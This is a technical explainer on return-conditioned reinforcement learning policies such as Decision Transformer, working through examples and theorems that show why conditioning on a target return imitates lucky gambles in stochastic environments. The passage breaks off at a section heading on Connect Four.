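# Why return-conditioned policies copy lucky gambles, and whether moderate targets prevent it

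## What is a return-conditioned policy, and how is it given a target?

A return-conditioned policy is a program that chooses actions based on its current situation and a target total score. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents earn numerical rewards for what they do. Most reinforcement learning methods look for the behaviour with the highest average score. A return-conditioned policy instead learns from recordings of past behaviour which actions tended to precede which scores, and its user then gives it a target score.

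### States, rewards and returns

The *agent* is whatever picks the actions, such as a program that steers a simulated robot or plays a video game, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment (the robot's joint angles, the picture on the screen), takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that may be zero or negative. The environment then moves to its next state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its *return*. Some papers count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but this doesn't affect anything below.

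A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance, such as going left 70 per cent of the time in a given state. The same policy can produce a return of 200 in one episode and 40 in the next. Its *expected return* is the average over many episodes.

How much the two differ depends partly on the environment. In a *deterministic* environment, the same action in the same state always leads to the same reward and next state, so a fixed list of actions from a fixed starting point always produces the same return. In a *stochastic* environment, the reward or next state can vary, so the return of a single episode depends on both the agent's actions and chance.

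The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recordings, such as an earlier version of the agent, a generator of random actions, or a group of human operators. Learning from a fixed stock of recordings, with no fresh trials, is called *offline reinforcement learning*, and it is the setting for most of the work described here.

### Training in hindsight, commanding in advance

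Before training, the trainer labels every step of every recorded episode with its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The label records how much reward followed when the agent took that action in that state. Nobody has to judge whether the action was good. The main observation in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) is that an action that led to a mediocre return is a good example of how to get a mediocre return.

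Next comes the fitting of a model to the labelled examples. Where states and actions are few, counting is enough. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate as a ratio:

P(action | state, return) = (recorded stretches that start in this state with this action and earn this return) ÷ (all recorded stretches that start in this state and earn this return)

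Real tasks have too many states for a table of counts, and most combinations of state and return never occur in the recordings, so a neural network replaces the table. Training adjusts the network to put as much probability as possible on the recorded action, given the state and the label. It does this by maximising the sum of log π(a | s, R) over all the examples, where π is the policy, a the action, s the state and R the return that followed. This is supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that produces image classifiers. It was attractive because conventional methods, which estimate the long-run value of actions from their own earlier estimates, can be unstable and hard to tune.

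When the policy is used, no return has followed yet to serve as the label, so the user enters the return they want, called the *target return*. The policy then outputs actions in the proportions in which they preceded that return in the recordings. A network can also learn to ignore the extra number. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply appended the command to the state, and both they and Kumar and colleagues did better when the command multiplied signals inside the network.

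As the episode proceeds, part of the target comes in, and the command has to shrink accordingly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, use a plain subtraction after each step:

next return-to-go = current return-to-go − reward just received

Suppose a cart passes three stalls in order. At each stall it picks up either a light crate, worth 1, or a heavy crate, worth 3, and the result of each choice is certain. The recordings contain each of the eight possible episodes once, so the recorded returns are 3, 5, 7 and 9. The user sets a target return of 7.

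| Stall | Return-to-go | Recorded continuations that earn it | Probability of heavy | Crate taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | heavy-heavy-light, heavy-light-heavy, light-heavy-heavy | 2/3 | light | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | heavy-heavy | 1 | heavy | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | heavy | 1 | heavy | 3 |

The total is 7, as commanded. If the policy had drawn a heavy crate first, the return-to-go would have dropped to 4, two continuations would have matched (heavy-light and light-heavy), and the total would again have been 7. The subtraction is essential because two crates earn at most 6, so no recorded continuation would have matched a command still at 7 when the cart reached the second stall.

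The same reasoning applies to any deterministic task with fixed-length episodes, provided that the state includes the step number and the model has learned the recorded proportions exactly. In such a task, the policy always hits its target if some recording earned that return from the starting state. The policy gives an action positive probability only if some recording took it in the current state and earned the current return-to-go from there. Taking the action now produces the same reward and next state as in that recording, so the recording also earned the reduced return-to-go from the new state. The argument repeats until the episode ends with a return-to-go of zero.

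A negative reward raises the return-to-go, so after a loss of 10 it goes up by 10. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, losses could push the commanded return above anything the agent could still earn, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

### From 2019 to current practice

Three reports set out the method in 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, named it and described the general scheme, Srivastava and colleagues ran the first experiments, and Kumar and colleagues concurrently developed much the same algorithm. The method is "upside down" because it takes a return as input and outputs an action, whereas a conventional value function takes a state and an action and predicts the expected return. The input return is the amount one particular episode earned, which, as Srivastava and colleagues remark, is not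 an expected value.

Their commands also included a time limit, which can change which action is selected. In their toy task, one action earns 2 but leads to a state where the only available move has a reward of −1, while the other action earns 1 and ends the episode. A command to earn 1 selects the second action if the limit is one step, but the first if it is two. Schmidhuber also described commands to earn more than a given amount, instead of that amount.

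These early agents gathered their own data. They acted, labelled the results, retrained and then received a more ambitious target. Srivastava and colleagues drew each new target from the range between the average return of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it. Their agent beat two standard baselines on a dodging game but trailed one of them on LunarLander. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their method performed significantly worse than the best algorithms of the day.

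Decision Transformer made the approach widely known in 2021. It learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of gathering new data in a loop. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reads the recent returns-to-go, states and actions and predicts the next action. Chen and colleagues introduced it with a shortest-path problem in which each step spent away from the goal gives a reward of −1. They trained the model on random walks through a network of nodes. When given the highest possible return from each node as its target, it produced optimal paths that were not in the training data. Trained on 1 per cent of a standard set of Atari recordings, it was competitive with Conservative Q-Learning, a strong value-based method, on three of four games. On simulated locomotion it averaged 74.7 against Conservative Q-Learning's 63.9, on a scale where 100 is expert level.

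Later in 2021, *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues) reached competitive scores with a plain two-layer network instead of a transformer, though its results were comparatively poor on data from random behaviour. The title abbreviates "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", which became a common name for this family of methods.

An even simpler method, filtered behaviour cloning, discards the low-scoring episodes and imitates the rest without a target. When Chen and colleagues tested it on a group of control tasks, copying the top 10 per cent of the data averaged 56.7, while Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. Filtered cloning did much worse on Atari, where there was far less data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) returned to the comparison in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, using robotic manipulation and locomotion tasks in which rewards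 are rare. Filtered cloning matched or beat Decision Transformer on these tasks, and they question whether Decision Transformer is ever the better choice.

In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) feed the return-to-go into the network by a separate route, which shortens the transformer's input sequence by a third, and report scores comparable to the best on the usual benchmarks. They note that users generally set the starting target *above* the highest return possible in theory, to push the model towards its best behaviour, and that a target too high or too low hurts performance. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the target return as a setting that can add a lot of tuning work when nobody knows a suitable value.

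A related and much more common method has no adjustable target. Developers of language models sample many answers to a question, keep those that pass some check, and fine-tune the model on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, classes both this method and Decision Transformer as "success conditioning", which he calls a core component of the training that follows a language model's initial training. His examples include STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy is P(action | state, success), which is return conditioning with a return that can only be 0 or 1 and a target fixed at 1. Russo also notes that writing text is a deterministic environment. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the new state is the old text with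 that addition. This stops being true once somebody replies, and Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, count holding a conversation among the stochastic tasks, along with driving a car.

### Why the method looked sound, and why a moderate target appeals

Good scores on the standard benchmarks are limited evidence that return-conditioned policies work in general. Paster and colleagues point out that most offline test suites, including the Atari games and the locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, are deterministic or close to it, so an agent that repeats a successful sequence of actions will usually succeed again.

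The inventors of return-conditioned policies knew they were relying on past returns being repeatable. Srivastava and colleagues chose their evaluation targets on the assumption that a return achieved once could be achieved again with high probability, and wrote that this assumption fails in arbitrarily stochastic environments. Schmidhuber treated the deterministic case first, proposed commanding *expected* rewards in stochastic environments, and mentioned the danger of an agent "misled by a few lucky past experiences". Chen and colleagues left stochastic settings to future work and suggested that one might condition on a distribution of returns.

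An agent that maximises expected return will choose a bizarre plan over a sensible one if the bizarre plan scores even slightly higher. A return-conditioned policy seems to let its user choose how high it aims. Given a moderate target, it should act as the behaviour policy did in episodes with moderate returns, which are common in the recordings and presumably unremarkable. For example, the cart with a target of 5 picks up one heavy crate and two light ones and never tries for 9. If so, the policy resembles a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, or a quantilizer, which samples from the better part of a trusted range of actions.

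Experiments provide some evidence that a policy's target return controls the return it achieves. Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained LunarLander agent a range of target returns, averaged its results over 100 episodes for each target, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between target and achieved returns. Chen and colleagues found high correlations on every task they tried and an almost perfect match on several, including Pong and two of the simulated walkers.

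Low targets need more care than these figures suggest. The LunarLander agent trained on a store that kept only the best episodes so far, so its training data rarely included low returns after the early stages. Some agents trained this way did not produce very low returns when given very low targets. For a moderate target to work, the designer has to keep moderate episodes in the data, but the best scores come from filtering them out.

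The correlations concern the total reward a policy earns, but a moderate target is meant to produce moderate behaviour. That works only if a moderate total indicates moderate behaviour. It does in the crate task, because the choice of crates alone determines the total, but this isn't guaranteed when chance also affects the total.

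## Why does conditioning on a return copy actions that were only lucky?

A recorded return doesn't show how much of it came from the agent's action and how much from luck. The effect on the policy is easiest to calculate when an episode has only one decision.

### The re-weighting formula

A perfectly fitted policy gives each action its share of the recordings that earned the target return from the current state. Bayes' rule rewrites that share as a product:

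π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) ÷ P(R | s)

Here β is the behaviour policy, so β(a | s) is the proportion of recordings from state s in which the agent took action a. P(R | s, a) is the fraction of those attempts that earned R, which is the action's *hit rate*. P(R | s) is the hit rate across all recordings from s, whatever the action. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive the formula for unlimited data in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) and describe the result as a re-weighting of the behaviour policy. The formula also holds at each step of a longer episode, though later decisions add complications.

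Conditioning on a return makes an action more probable than it was in the data if its hit rate is above average, and less probable if it is below. The change depends only on how the action's hit rate compares with the average, not on its expected return or the returns of episodes that missed the target. Two actions that are equally common in the data and hit the target equally often therefore get the same probability, even if one misses by much more than the other.

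In a deterministic environment this omission is harmless, because every hit rate is either 0 or 1. In a stochastic environment, an action that hits the target one time in a hundred also gets some probability. How much depends on the alternatives. For two actions a and b in the same state, the overall hit rate cancels out:

π(a) ÷ π(b) = [β(a) ÷ β(b)] × [hit rate of a ÷ hit rate of b]

An action that almost always misses can therefore still dominate the policy, provided that the other actions miss even more often.

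### Three actions and four targets

Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single choice among three actions. The first is a slot machine that pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, for an average of −5. The second is a slot machine that pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The third is a safe action that always pays 1. The behaviour policy picks each a third of the time.

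Suppose there are 300 recordings, which match these probabilities exactly. Each action then appears 100 times. A total of 150 recordings earned a return of 1: all 100 of the safe action and the 50 winning plays of the second machine. A policy with a target of 1 therefore takes the safe action two thirds of the time and plays the second machine one third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

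So the policy loses money on average, even though one of its actions guarantees exactly the return the user asked for. The same calculation for each possible target gives the following results.

| Target return | Recordings that earned it | Resulting policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 plays of the first machine | always the first machine | −5 |
| 1 | 50 plays of the second machine, 100 safe actions | second machine 1/3, safe action 2/3 | −0.17 |
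| −6 | 50 plays of the second machine | always the second machine | −2.5 |
| −15 | 50 plays of the first machine | always the first machine | −5 |

The highest and lowest targets produce identical behaviour, because the best and worst prizes come from the same machine. The recordings have an average return of about −2.17, so a user who asks for a return of 5 gets a policy that does much worse than picking actions at random. No target makes the policy take the safe action every time.

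The policy also lacks *consistency*, meaning that its average return differs from its target. When the target is 5, the average return is 10 points too low, and when the target is −15, it is 10 points too high because the machine that produced the worst losses also wins half the time.

The size of the losses has no effect on how often the policy gambles. If the second machine's bad outcome were −6,000 instead of −6, a policy with a target of 1 would still play it a third of the time, because the machine's hit rate would still be one half. But the policy's average return would drop from −0.17 to about −999.

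Trained networks behave roughly as the formula predicts. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this task, and its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average return of each action, reached the maximum of 1. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because 100,000 steps is plenty for a task with three actions and five possible outcomes.

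### Retained gambles and amplified gambles

The policy fails in two ways on the gambling task. With a target of 1, it shows *retention*: it plays the second machine one third of the time, as often as in the data. Conditioning on the return doesn't change this share because the machine's hit rate, one half, equals the overall hit rate. With a target of 5, the policy shows *amplification*: the first machine's share rises from one third to 100%, so the policy gambles more often than the agent that produced the data.

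A conditioned policy can keep taking a worse action even when the target is exactly what the user wants. Russo considers two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, with recordings split evenly between them. Conditioning on success gives a policy that takes the worse action 49.5 per cent of the time. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to the better action. Russo regards this as a conservative failure that is easy to notice, because the new policy hardly differs from the old one.

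Conditioning on a high return can also make a bad action much less frequent but still leave it common. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with the free parameter set to 1 per cent, a good action earns 1 in 99 per cent of attempts and a bad one in 1 per cent. Otherwise, both earn 0. The behaviour policy takes the bad action 99 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 recordings, 100 contain the good action and 9,900 the bad one, and each action succeeds 99 times. With a target of 1, the policy therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. That is far better than the recordings' average of about 0.02, but far below the 0.99 it would average by always taking the good action. Changing the target doesn't help, because the only other recorded return is 0.

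Conditioning on a return does more damage when it makes the policy choose a lucky action more often than the data did. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a return of 100 with an action that always earns 10. The gamble earns 1 on average. If the user asks for 100, the highest return in the data, the policy takes the gamble every time, because no other action ever earned 100.

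This can happen even when the gamble is rare in the data. Suppose the behaviour policy tried it in only 1 per cent of episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, about 100 would contain the gamble, and it would have paid off in about one of those. With a target of 100, that one episode determines the new policy, which then always takes the gamble even though the behaviour policy almost never did.

The prize doesn't have to be large either. Another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, again with the parameter at 1 per cent, offers a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of 1. With a target of 1, the policy gives up the guaranteed 0.99 every time for a gamble that averages 0.01. A target of 0.99 would fix this case. A real network might also avoid the mistake by accident, since networks generalise between neighbouring returns and may not separate 0.99 from 1 so sharply.

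Conditioning can amplify an action's share by a factor of at most 1 ÷ P(R | s), because no hit rate can exceed 1. If half of the recordings from a state earned the target, no action's share can more than double. If one in 10,000 earned it, the limit is a factor of 10,000. This gives some support to using a moderate target, provided that moderate returns are common in the data. This limit doesn't address retention, which the policy showed in the gambling task with a target that half of the recordings had earned.

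### Better at hitting the target, worse on average

Conditioning on a return does improve something. Write q(a) for the hit rate of action a, and E for the average over the behaviour policy's choice of actions. The behaviour policy hits the target with probability E[q]. The conditioned policy multiplies each action's probability by q(a) ÷ E[q], so it hits the target with probability

E[q²] ÷ E[q]

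The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this is at least E[q]. Russo proves that the same holds over longer episodes when the policy conditions on a yes-or-no success, so exact conditioning never lowers the chance of that success.

In the gambling task, a target of 5 raises the chance of earning 5 from 1/6 to 1/2, and a target of 1 raises the chance of earning 1 from 1/2 to 5/6. In Yang and colleagues' example, if the recordings contain equal numbers of gambles and safe actions, a target of 100 raises the chance of earning 100 from 0.5 to 1 per cent but lowers the average return from 5.5 to 1.

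Whether this is a mistake depends on what the user wants. The 1 per cent gamble is the right choice for someone who needs 100 to repay a debt tonight and has no use for 10. But a return usually measures how good an outcome is, so 10 is worth having and −15 is worth avoiding. In that case the policy optimises the wrong quantity, and a more accurate network doesn't help. Russo similarly warns that training only on episodes whose return exceeds a threshold can speed up improvement but may pull the policy away from the true objective.

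### How filtering hides the losses

Return conditioning treats episodes with the desired return as demonstrations of how to achieve that return. Paster and colleagues object that these episodes give an unrealistic picture of the environment.

In the gambling task, 150 recordings have a return of 1. This set includes the 50 plays of the second machine that paid out and excludes the 50 that lost 6. The machine therefore looks exactly as reliable as the safe action, and an agent that saw only these recordings would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy would generate this set of episodes in the real environment, so it makes little sense to treat them as the work of an expert.

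A return-conditioned policy still trains on the losing plays. They are labeled −6, so the network learns from them what to do when the target is −6, but they don't make it less likely to choose the machine when the target is 1. A method that estimates expected returns instead averages all 100 plays and gets −2.5.

The filtered recordings correctly show that if an episode earned 1, the agent played the second machine with probability one third. It does not follow that playing that machine is a sensible way to earn 1, just as we learn very little about whether to buy a lottery ticket from the fact that every lottery millionaire bought one.

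Paster and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A perfectly fitted policy can hit a target that some recordings earned every time if and only if the environment responds to the agent's actions with the same probabilities in those recordings as in all the recordings. The second machine breaks this condition because it pays 1 in every play in the filtered set but in only half of its plays overall. Deterministic environments always satisfy it because filtering can't change the probability of a response that is already certain.

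Russo makes a related distinction between the states that appear in successful episodes and the states that a policy trained on those episodes will reach. Selecting successful episodes favours both good actions and lucky draws from the environment. The trained policy imitates the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". Yang and colleagues observe that the gamble for 100 would be a fine choice if the policy could also raise the 1 per cent chance of winning, but the environment determines that probability.

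### Observing a return and asking for one

A target return enters the network through the same input that carried observed returns during training. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, describes a wider family of errors that come from treating something the agent chose as something it observed.

Their main example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that include the expert's choices and the results but not the location of the prize. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the model learns to pick each box half the time. Once it has picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because there was always a prize when the expert opened box 1, but the true probability is one half.

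The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice was evidence of its location, but the model's own choice is not. In causal analysis, do(a) means that somebody set the action to a from outside, without the hidden information that normally influences it. The probability that the prize is in box 1 is 1 given that the expert opened box 1, but it stays at one half given do(box 1). The hidden location is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the recorded action and its result.

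Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to target returns. Setting a target is also a choice, and a model that conditions on it as though it were an observation draws false conclusions about hidden facts. In the gambling task, the hidden fact is whether the second machine is about to win or lose. A recorded return of 1 from this machine shows that it won. A user who types in a target of 1 has learned nothing about the next play, but the network treats the typed number as if it were a recorded result.

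Unlike the box example, the gambling task has no confounder, because the behaviour policy picked its actions at random, without information about the next payout. Average returns calculated from those recordings are correct, so Conservative Q-Learning could solve the task. In the box recordings, both boxes appear to pay off every time, so a method that averages returns would also fail. Ortega and colleagues note that a model can safely condition on its own past actions if there are no confounders, or if its observations reveal enough of the hidden information. But a return-conditioned policy can still copy lucky actions when either condition holds.

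Treating the target as an intervention too doesn't solve the problem, because the return comes after the action, and setting it from outside gives no information about which action preceded it. Formally, P(a | s, do(R)) is β(a | s), the behaviour policy. In the gambling task, this policy picks actions at random and averages −2.17, which is worse than the −0.17 from conditioning on a return of 1. A recorded return reflects both which actions tend to do well and luck that won't repeat, and a single total gives no way to separate the two.

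## What changes when one decision follows another?

When a task has only one decision, luck comes after the choice and can't influence it. In a longer episode, early luck changes the later choices. It affects which state the agent reaches next. It also affects the command the policy receives there, because each reward lowers the return-to-go.

### A coin flip before the choice

This two-step task is an invented example. In the first step, a fair coin flip determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent makes no choice. In the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. The gamble's average reward is −8.8, so the best policy always chooses the safe action, for an average return of 1.5 over the two steps.

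Suppose 400 recordings match these probabilities exactly. A return of 2 occurs in 110 of them. In 100 of these, the coin gave a reward of 1 and the agent played safe. In the other 10, the coin gave 0 and the agent won the gamble.

Now a user gives an exactly fitted policy a target return of 2. If the coin pays 1, the return-to-go drops to 1. Only the safe action ever earned 1 in the second step, so the policy plays safe and finishes with 2. If the coin pays 0, the return-to-go stays at 2. Only the gamble ever earned that much, so the policy gambles. The average return is

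1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−8.8) = −3.4

The target was modest. It was only half a point above the average for safe play, and more than a quarter of the recordings had reached it.

The policy responds to each coin result exactly as the agent did in the successful recordings, but good luck is far more common in those recordings than it will be for the policy. The coin paid 1 in 91 per cent of the successful recordings, compared with half the time when the policy is in use. The gamble appears in 9 per cent of those recordings and always wins, while the policy gambles in half of its episodes and loses nine out of ten of those gambles.

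The losses would be just as large if gambles were rare in the data. Suppose the behaviour policy gambled in only 1 per cent of episodes and averaged 1.40. When the coin paid 0, winning gambles would still be the only recordings that match a return-to-go of 2, so the conditioned policy would still average −3.4. It would earn exactly 2 in 55 per cent of episodes, compared with 49.55 per cent for the behaviour policy, which is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate.

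In the crate task, subtracting each reward from the return-to-go kept the command achievable. Here the same subtraction makes the policy gamble after bad luck, because the second step has to make up the first step's shortfall. Losing a gamble partway through a longer episode would make this worse, because losses raise the return-to-go.

### When no recording matches the return-to-go

A lower target causes a different problem. With a target of 1, the policy plays safe if the coin pays 0. If the coin pays 1, the return-to-go drops to 0. The second step only paid 1, 2 or −10 in the recorded data, so the data don't determine what the policy should do there.

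| Target return | Coin pays | Return-to-go | Second-step actions that earned it | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | gamble | gamble |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | none | depends on the network |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | safe | safe |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | gamble | gamble |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none | depends on the network |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | safe | safe |

No recorded return, used as a target, guarantees safe play after both results of the coin. With a target of 1, the average return could be anything from −3.4 to 1.5, depending on how the network extrapolates. If the network reverts to the behaviour policy and gambles half the time after the coin gives 1, the average is −0.95.

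Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested trained networks on a deterministic task in which a point moves around a plane with a wall and earns rewards for being in a goal region. In their easier dataset, some recordings began at the start position and moved upwards without reaching the goal, while others began further along and reached it. They evaluated the networks from the start position, with a commanded return that no recording from there had earned. A plain network did almost as well as conventional value-based methods. It followed the behaviour policy at first, which happened to lead to states from which other recordings reached the goal. Decision Transformer failed completely because it also conditioned on the episode so far, and every recording with that history continued to the top of the plane. In the harder dataset, additional recordings went from the start position in the wrong direction,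 and the plain network failed too.

Extrapolation sometimes works better than this. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set Decision Transformer's targets above the highest return in its training data, and it achieved higher returns than any episode in that data.

In both experiments, the command was unmatched from the start rather than becoming unmatched through luck during the episode. Chen et al. and Paster et al. also average the returns for each target over episodes with lucky and unlucky starts, so these averages don't show whether trained policies gamble more after early losses.

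Real networks may respond less sharply to the return-to-go than the exact calculation implies. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) cites experiments in which trained policies often used it too little. A policy that ignored it would imitate the behaviour policy. Imitation would be much safer if gambles were rare in the data, but in the original coin task it would again average −3.4, because the behaviour policy gambles half the time.

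Over a long episode, luck can also turn an ordinary target into an extreme one. Suppose an episode has 110 steps, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip whatever the agent does, and the user sets a target of 55, the average return. In about 18 per cent of episodes, the agent earns 45 or less in the first 100 steps, which leaves a return-to-go of at least 10 for the last ten. Only one recorded episode in 1,024 earned 10 in those steps, and none earned more. In another 18 per cent, the agent has already earned 55 or more, and the return-to-go is 0 or negative. So by the last ten steps, an average target has become extreme in more than a third of episodes. If those steps also offered a gamble with a large prize, the episodes that won it might be the only recordings that matched a high return-to-go.

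### When a policy can hit its target every time

Paster and colleagues state their condition for hitting a target every time as Theorem 2.1, which also covers longer episodes. Here τ is an episode, I(τ) is the feature of it that the command refers to, such as its return, and z is the commanded value. The distance between the achieved and commanded values is D(I(τ), z). They call z *consistently achievable* from a starting state s₀ if this distance is zero on average. A distance can't be negative, so an average of zero means every episode hits z exactly. This is stricter than consistency, which only requires the average return to match the target.

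The theorem assumes an exactly fitted policy and a value z that some recordings from s₀ achieved. It states that z is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step t,

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and a₀ to aₜ₋₁ are the actions so far. The conditions also include the states in between. The left side is the probability of the next state in all recordings with this history, and the right side is its probability in those that went on to achieve z. If the two are equal, knowing that an episode hit the target reveals nothing about the environment's chance events. In the coin task, the probability that the coin pays 1 is 1/2 on the left and, for a target of 2, 10/11 on the right. (The theorem treats the reward as fixed by the state and action, so a random payout has to count as part of the next state.)

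The "if" half of the theorem holds because the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the successful recordings. If the environment also responds with the same probabilities as in those recordings, the policy generates the same mix of episodes, all of which achieve z.

The "only if" half is too strong for tasks with more than one step. Suppose a coin sends the agent to room A or room B, and each room has a button that gives a reward of 1 and a lever that gives 0. The behaviour policy presses the button half the time in room A and 90 per cent of the time in room B. With a target of 1, the conditioned policy always presses the button and always gets 1. But only 36 per cent of the successful recordings went through room A, compared with 50 per cent of all recordings, so the equation doesn't hold. The published proof of this half shows that the conditioned policy's episodes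 all hit the target, but that doesn't make the two probabilities in the recordings equal.

A weaker condition is enough, namely that at every point the policy can reach, including the end of the episode, some recording with the same history achieved z. Good luck may be more common in the successful recordings than in reality, as long as the agent can still reach the target after bad luck. For a single decision followed by a single chance event, the two conditions are the same, because the agent has no later choice that could make up for bad luck. In the coin task with a target of 2, the condition fails when the agent loses the gamble.

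Paster and colleagues had already corrected an earlier version of the theorem, which covered policies that use only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample with two consecutive choices, each either 0 or 1, in a deterministic environment. If the goal is for the two choices to differ, each choice is 0 in half of the successful recordings and 1 in the other half. A policy without memory of its first choice therefore picks both at random and fails half the time. The corrected theorem requires a policy with memory, and its condition depends on the whole history.

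The return-to-go can supply some of this memory. Suppose each choice pays a reward equal to its number, so the goal is a return of 1. If the command stays at 1 throughout, a policy without memory earns 0 or 2 in half of its episodes. If the return-to-go drops by the first reward, the policy can use the second command to identify the remaining choice, and it earns 1 every time. Its average return is 1 in both cases. Yang and colleagues prove that a guarantee about averages holds even without memory, provided that the environment's responses depend only on the current state and action and that the command contains no information about the randomness in rewards or next states.

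### How far short of the target the policy can fall

Theorem 2.1 doesn't indicate how much damage a small amount of randomness can do. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an upper limit for an exactly fitted policy:

average target − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

- H, the *horizon*, is the number of steps in an episode. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H.
- ε measures the randomness of the environment. For every state and action there is one usual reward and next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
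- α is the coverage of the target. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recordings earned the return that the user commands there.

The limit also assumes that the return-to-go drops by the amount of each reward received. The starting state may be random, because the user can set a different target for each starting state.

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which something unusual can happen, and the other comes from the largest loss a single surprise can cause. The 1/α term appears because conditioning can make a lucky event up to 1/α times as common in the successful recordings as in the full data.

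With ten steps, a randomness ε of 0.001 and a target that a tenth of the recordings earned, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recording in 100 earned the target, the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the policy could lose. In the coin task ε is 1/2, so the formula gives no useful limit.

Some randomness has this effect even in a nearly deterministic environment. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of a reliable action that the behaviour policy rarely takes, ε is only 0.01, but just 1.98 per cent of recordings earned 1. With a target of 1, the formula limits the shortfall to about 0.525, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. The limit is useful only if ε is small compared with α, so that luck explains only a small share of the successes.

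This example shows that low randomness isn't enough for a general guarantee if few recordings earned the target, but not that the method fails in every stochastic environment. The policy in the two-room task is optimal even though a fair coin decides which room it enters. This contradicts *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes the result as a proof that return-conditioned policies are optimal *only* under near-deterministic dynamics and other strong assumptions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples with chance outcomes have just one decision each, so they don't test whether the shortfall grows with the square of the horizon.

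Longer episodes can also reduce the coverage. In another of their examples, which is fully deterministic, the first action leads to a good branch or a poor one. On the good branch, each reward of 1 requires an action that the behaviour policy takes a tenth of the time. On the poor branch, each reward of 0.5 requires an action that it takes half the time. A return of 5 therefore takes five such actions on the good branch or ten on the poor branch, where it is about 98 times as common. A policy with a target of 5 will hit it but will almost always choose the poor branch. In a 20-step episode, only targets above 10 make the good branch more likely, and at most one recording in ten billion has a return that high.

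Here the luck lies in the behaviour policy's own random choices. *ACT* (2023) traces the problem to calculating the return-to-go from the rest of a single recorded episode. A good first action gets a low label if the agent plays badly afterwards. Value-based methods can combine a good first action from one episode with good later actions from another.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed that low coverage hurts performance in practice, using another version of the moving-point task. The goal region gave a reward of 1 per step, but a larger ring around it gave −1. The recordings were random walks, and a walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so few if any recordings had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, they performed well, though not as well as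 the best value-based method.

Their second theorem, which covers networks trained on limited data, requires good coverage at every state in which the policy receives a command, not just at the start. In the coin task with a target of 2, coverage is 27.5 per cent before the coin flip but 5 per cent after a coin that pays 0. The upper limit on the loss from imperfect training shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. More data doesn't reduce the shortfall in the first theorem, which already assumes unlimited data.

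## What have tests in stochastic games, control and driving tasks shown?

Return-conditioned policies have scored below methods that account for chance in nearly every stochastic task described here. A low score doesn't show that a policy prefers gambles, because the policy may have confused skilled play with lucky play without taking unusual risks, or may just have learned the task badly. Most studies report only the average return, which doesn't show how often a policy took a dangerous action or how much damage followed. A test for a preference for gambles must include a known gamble and a way to tell whether the policy took it.

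### Connect Four against an opponent that misses blocks

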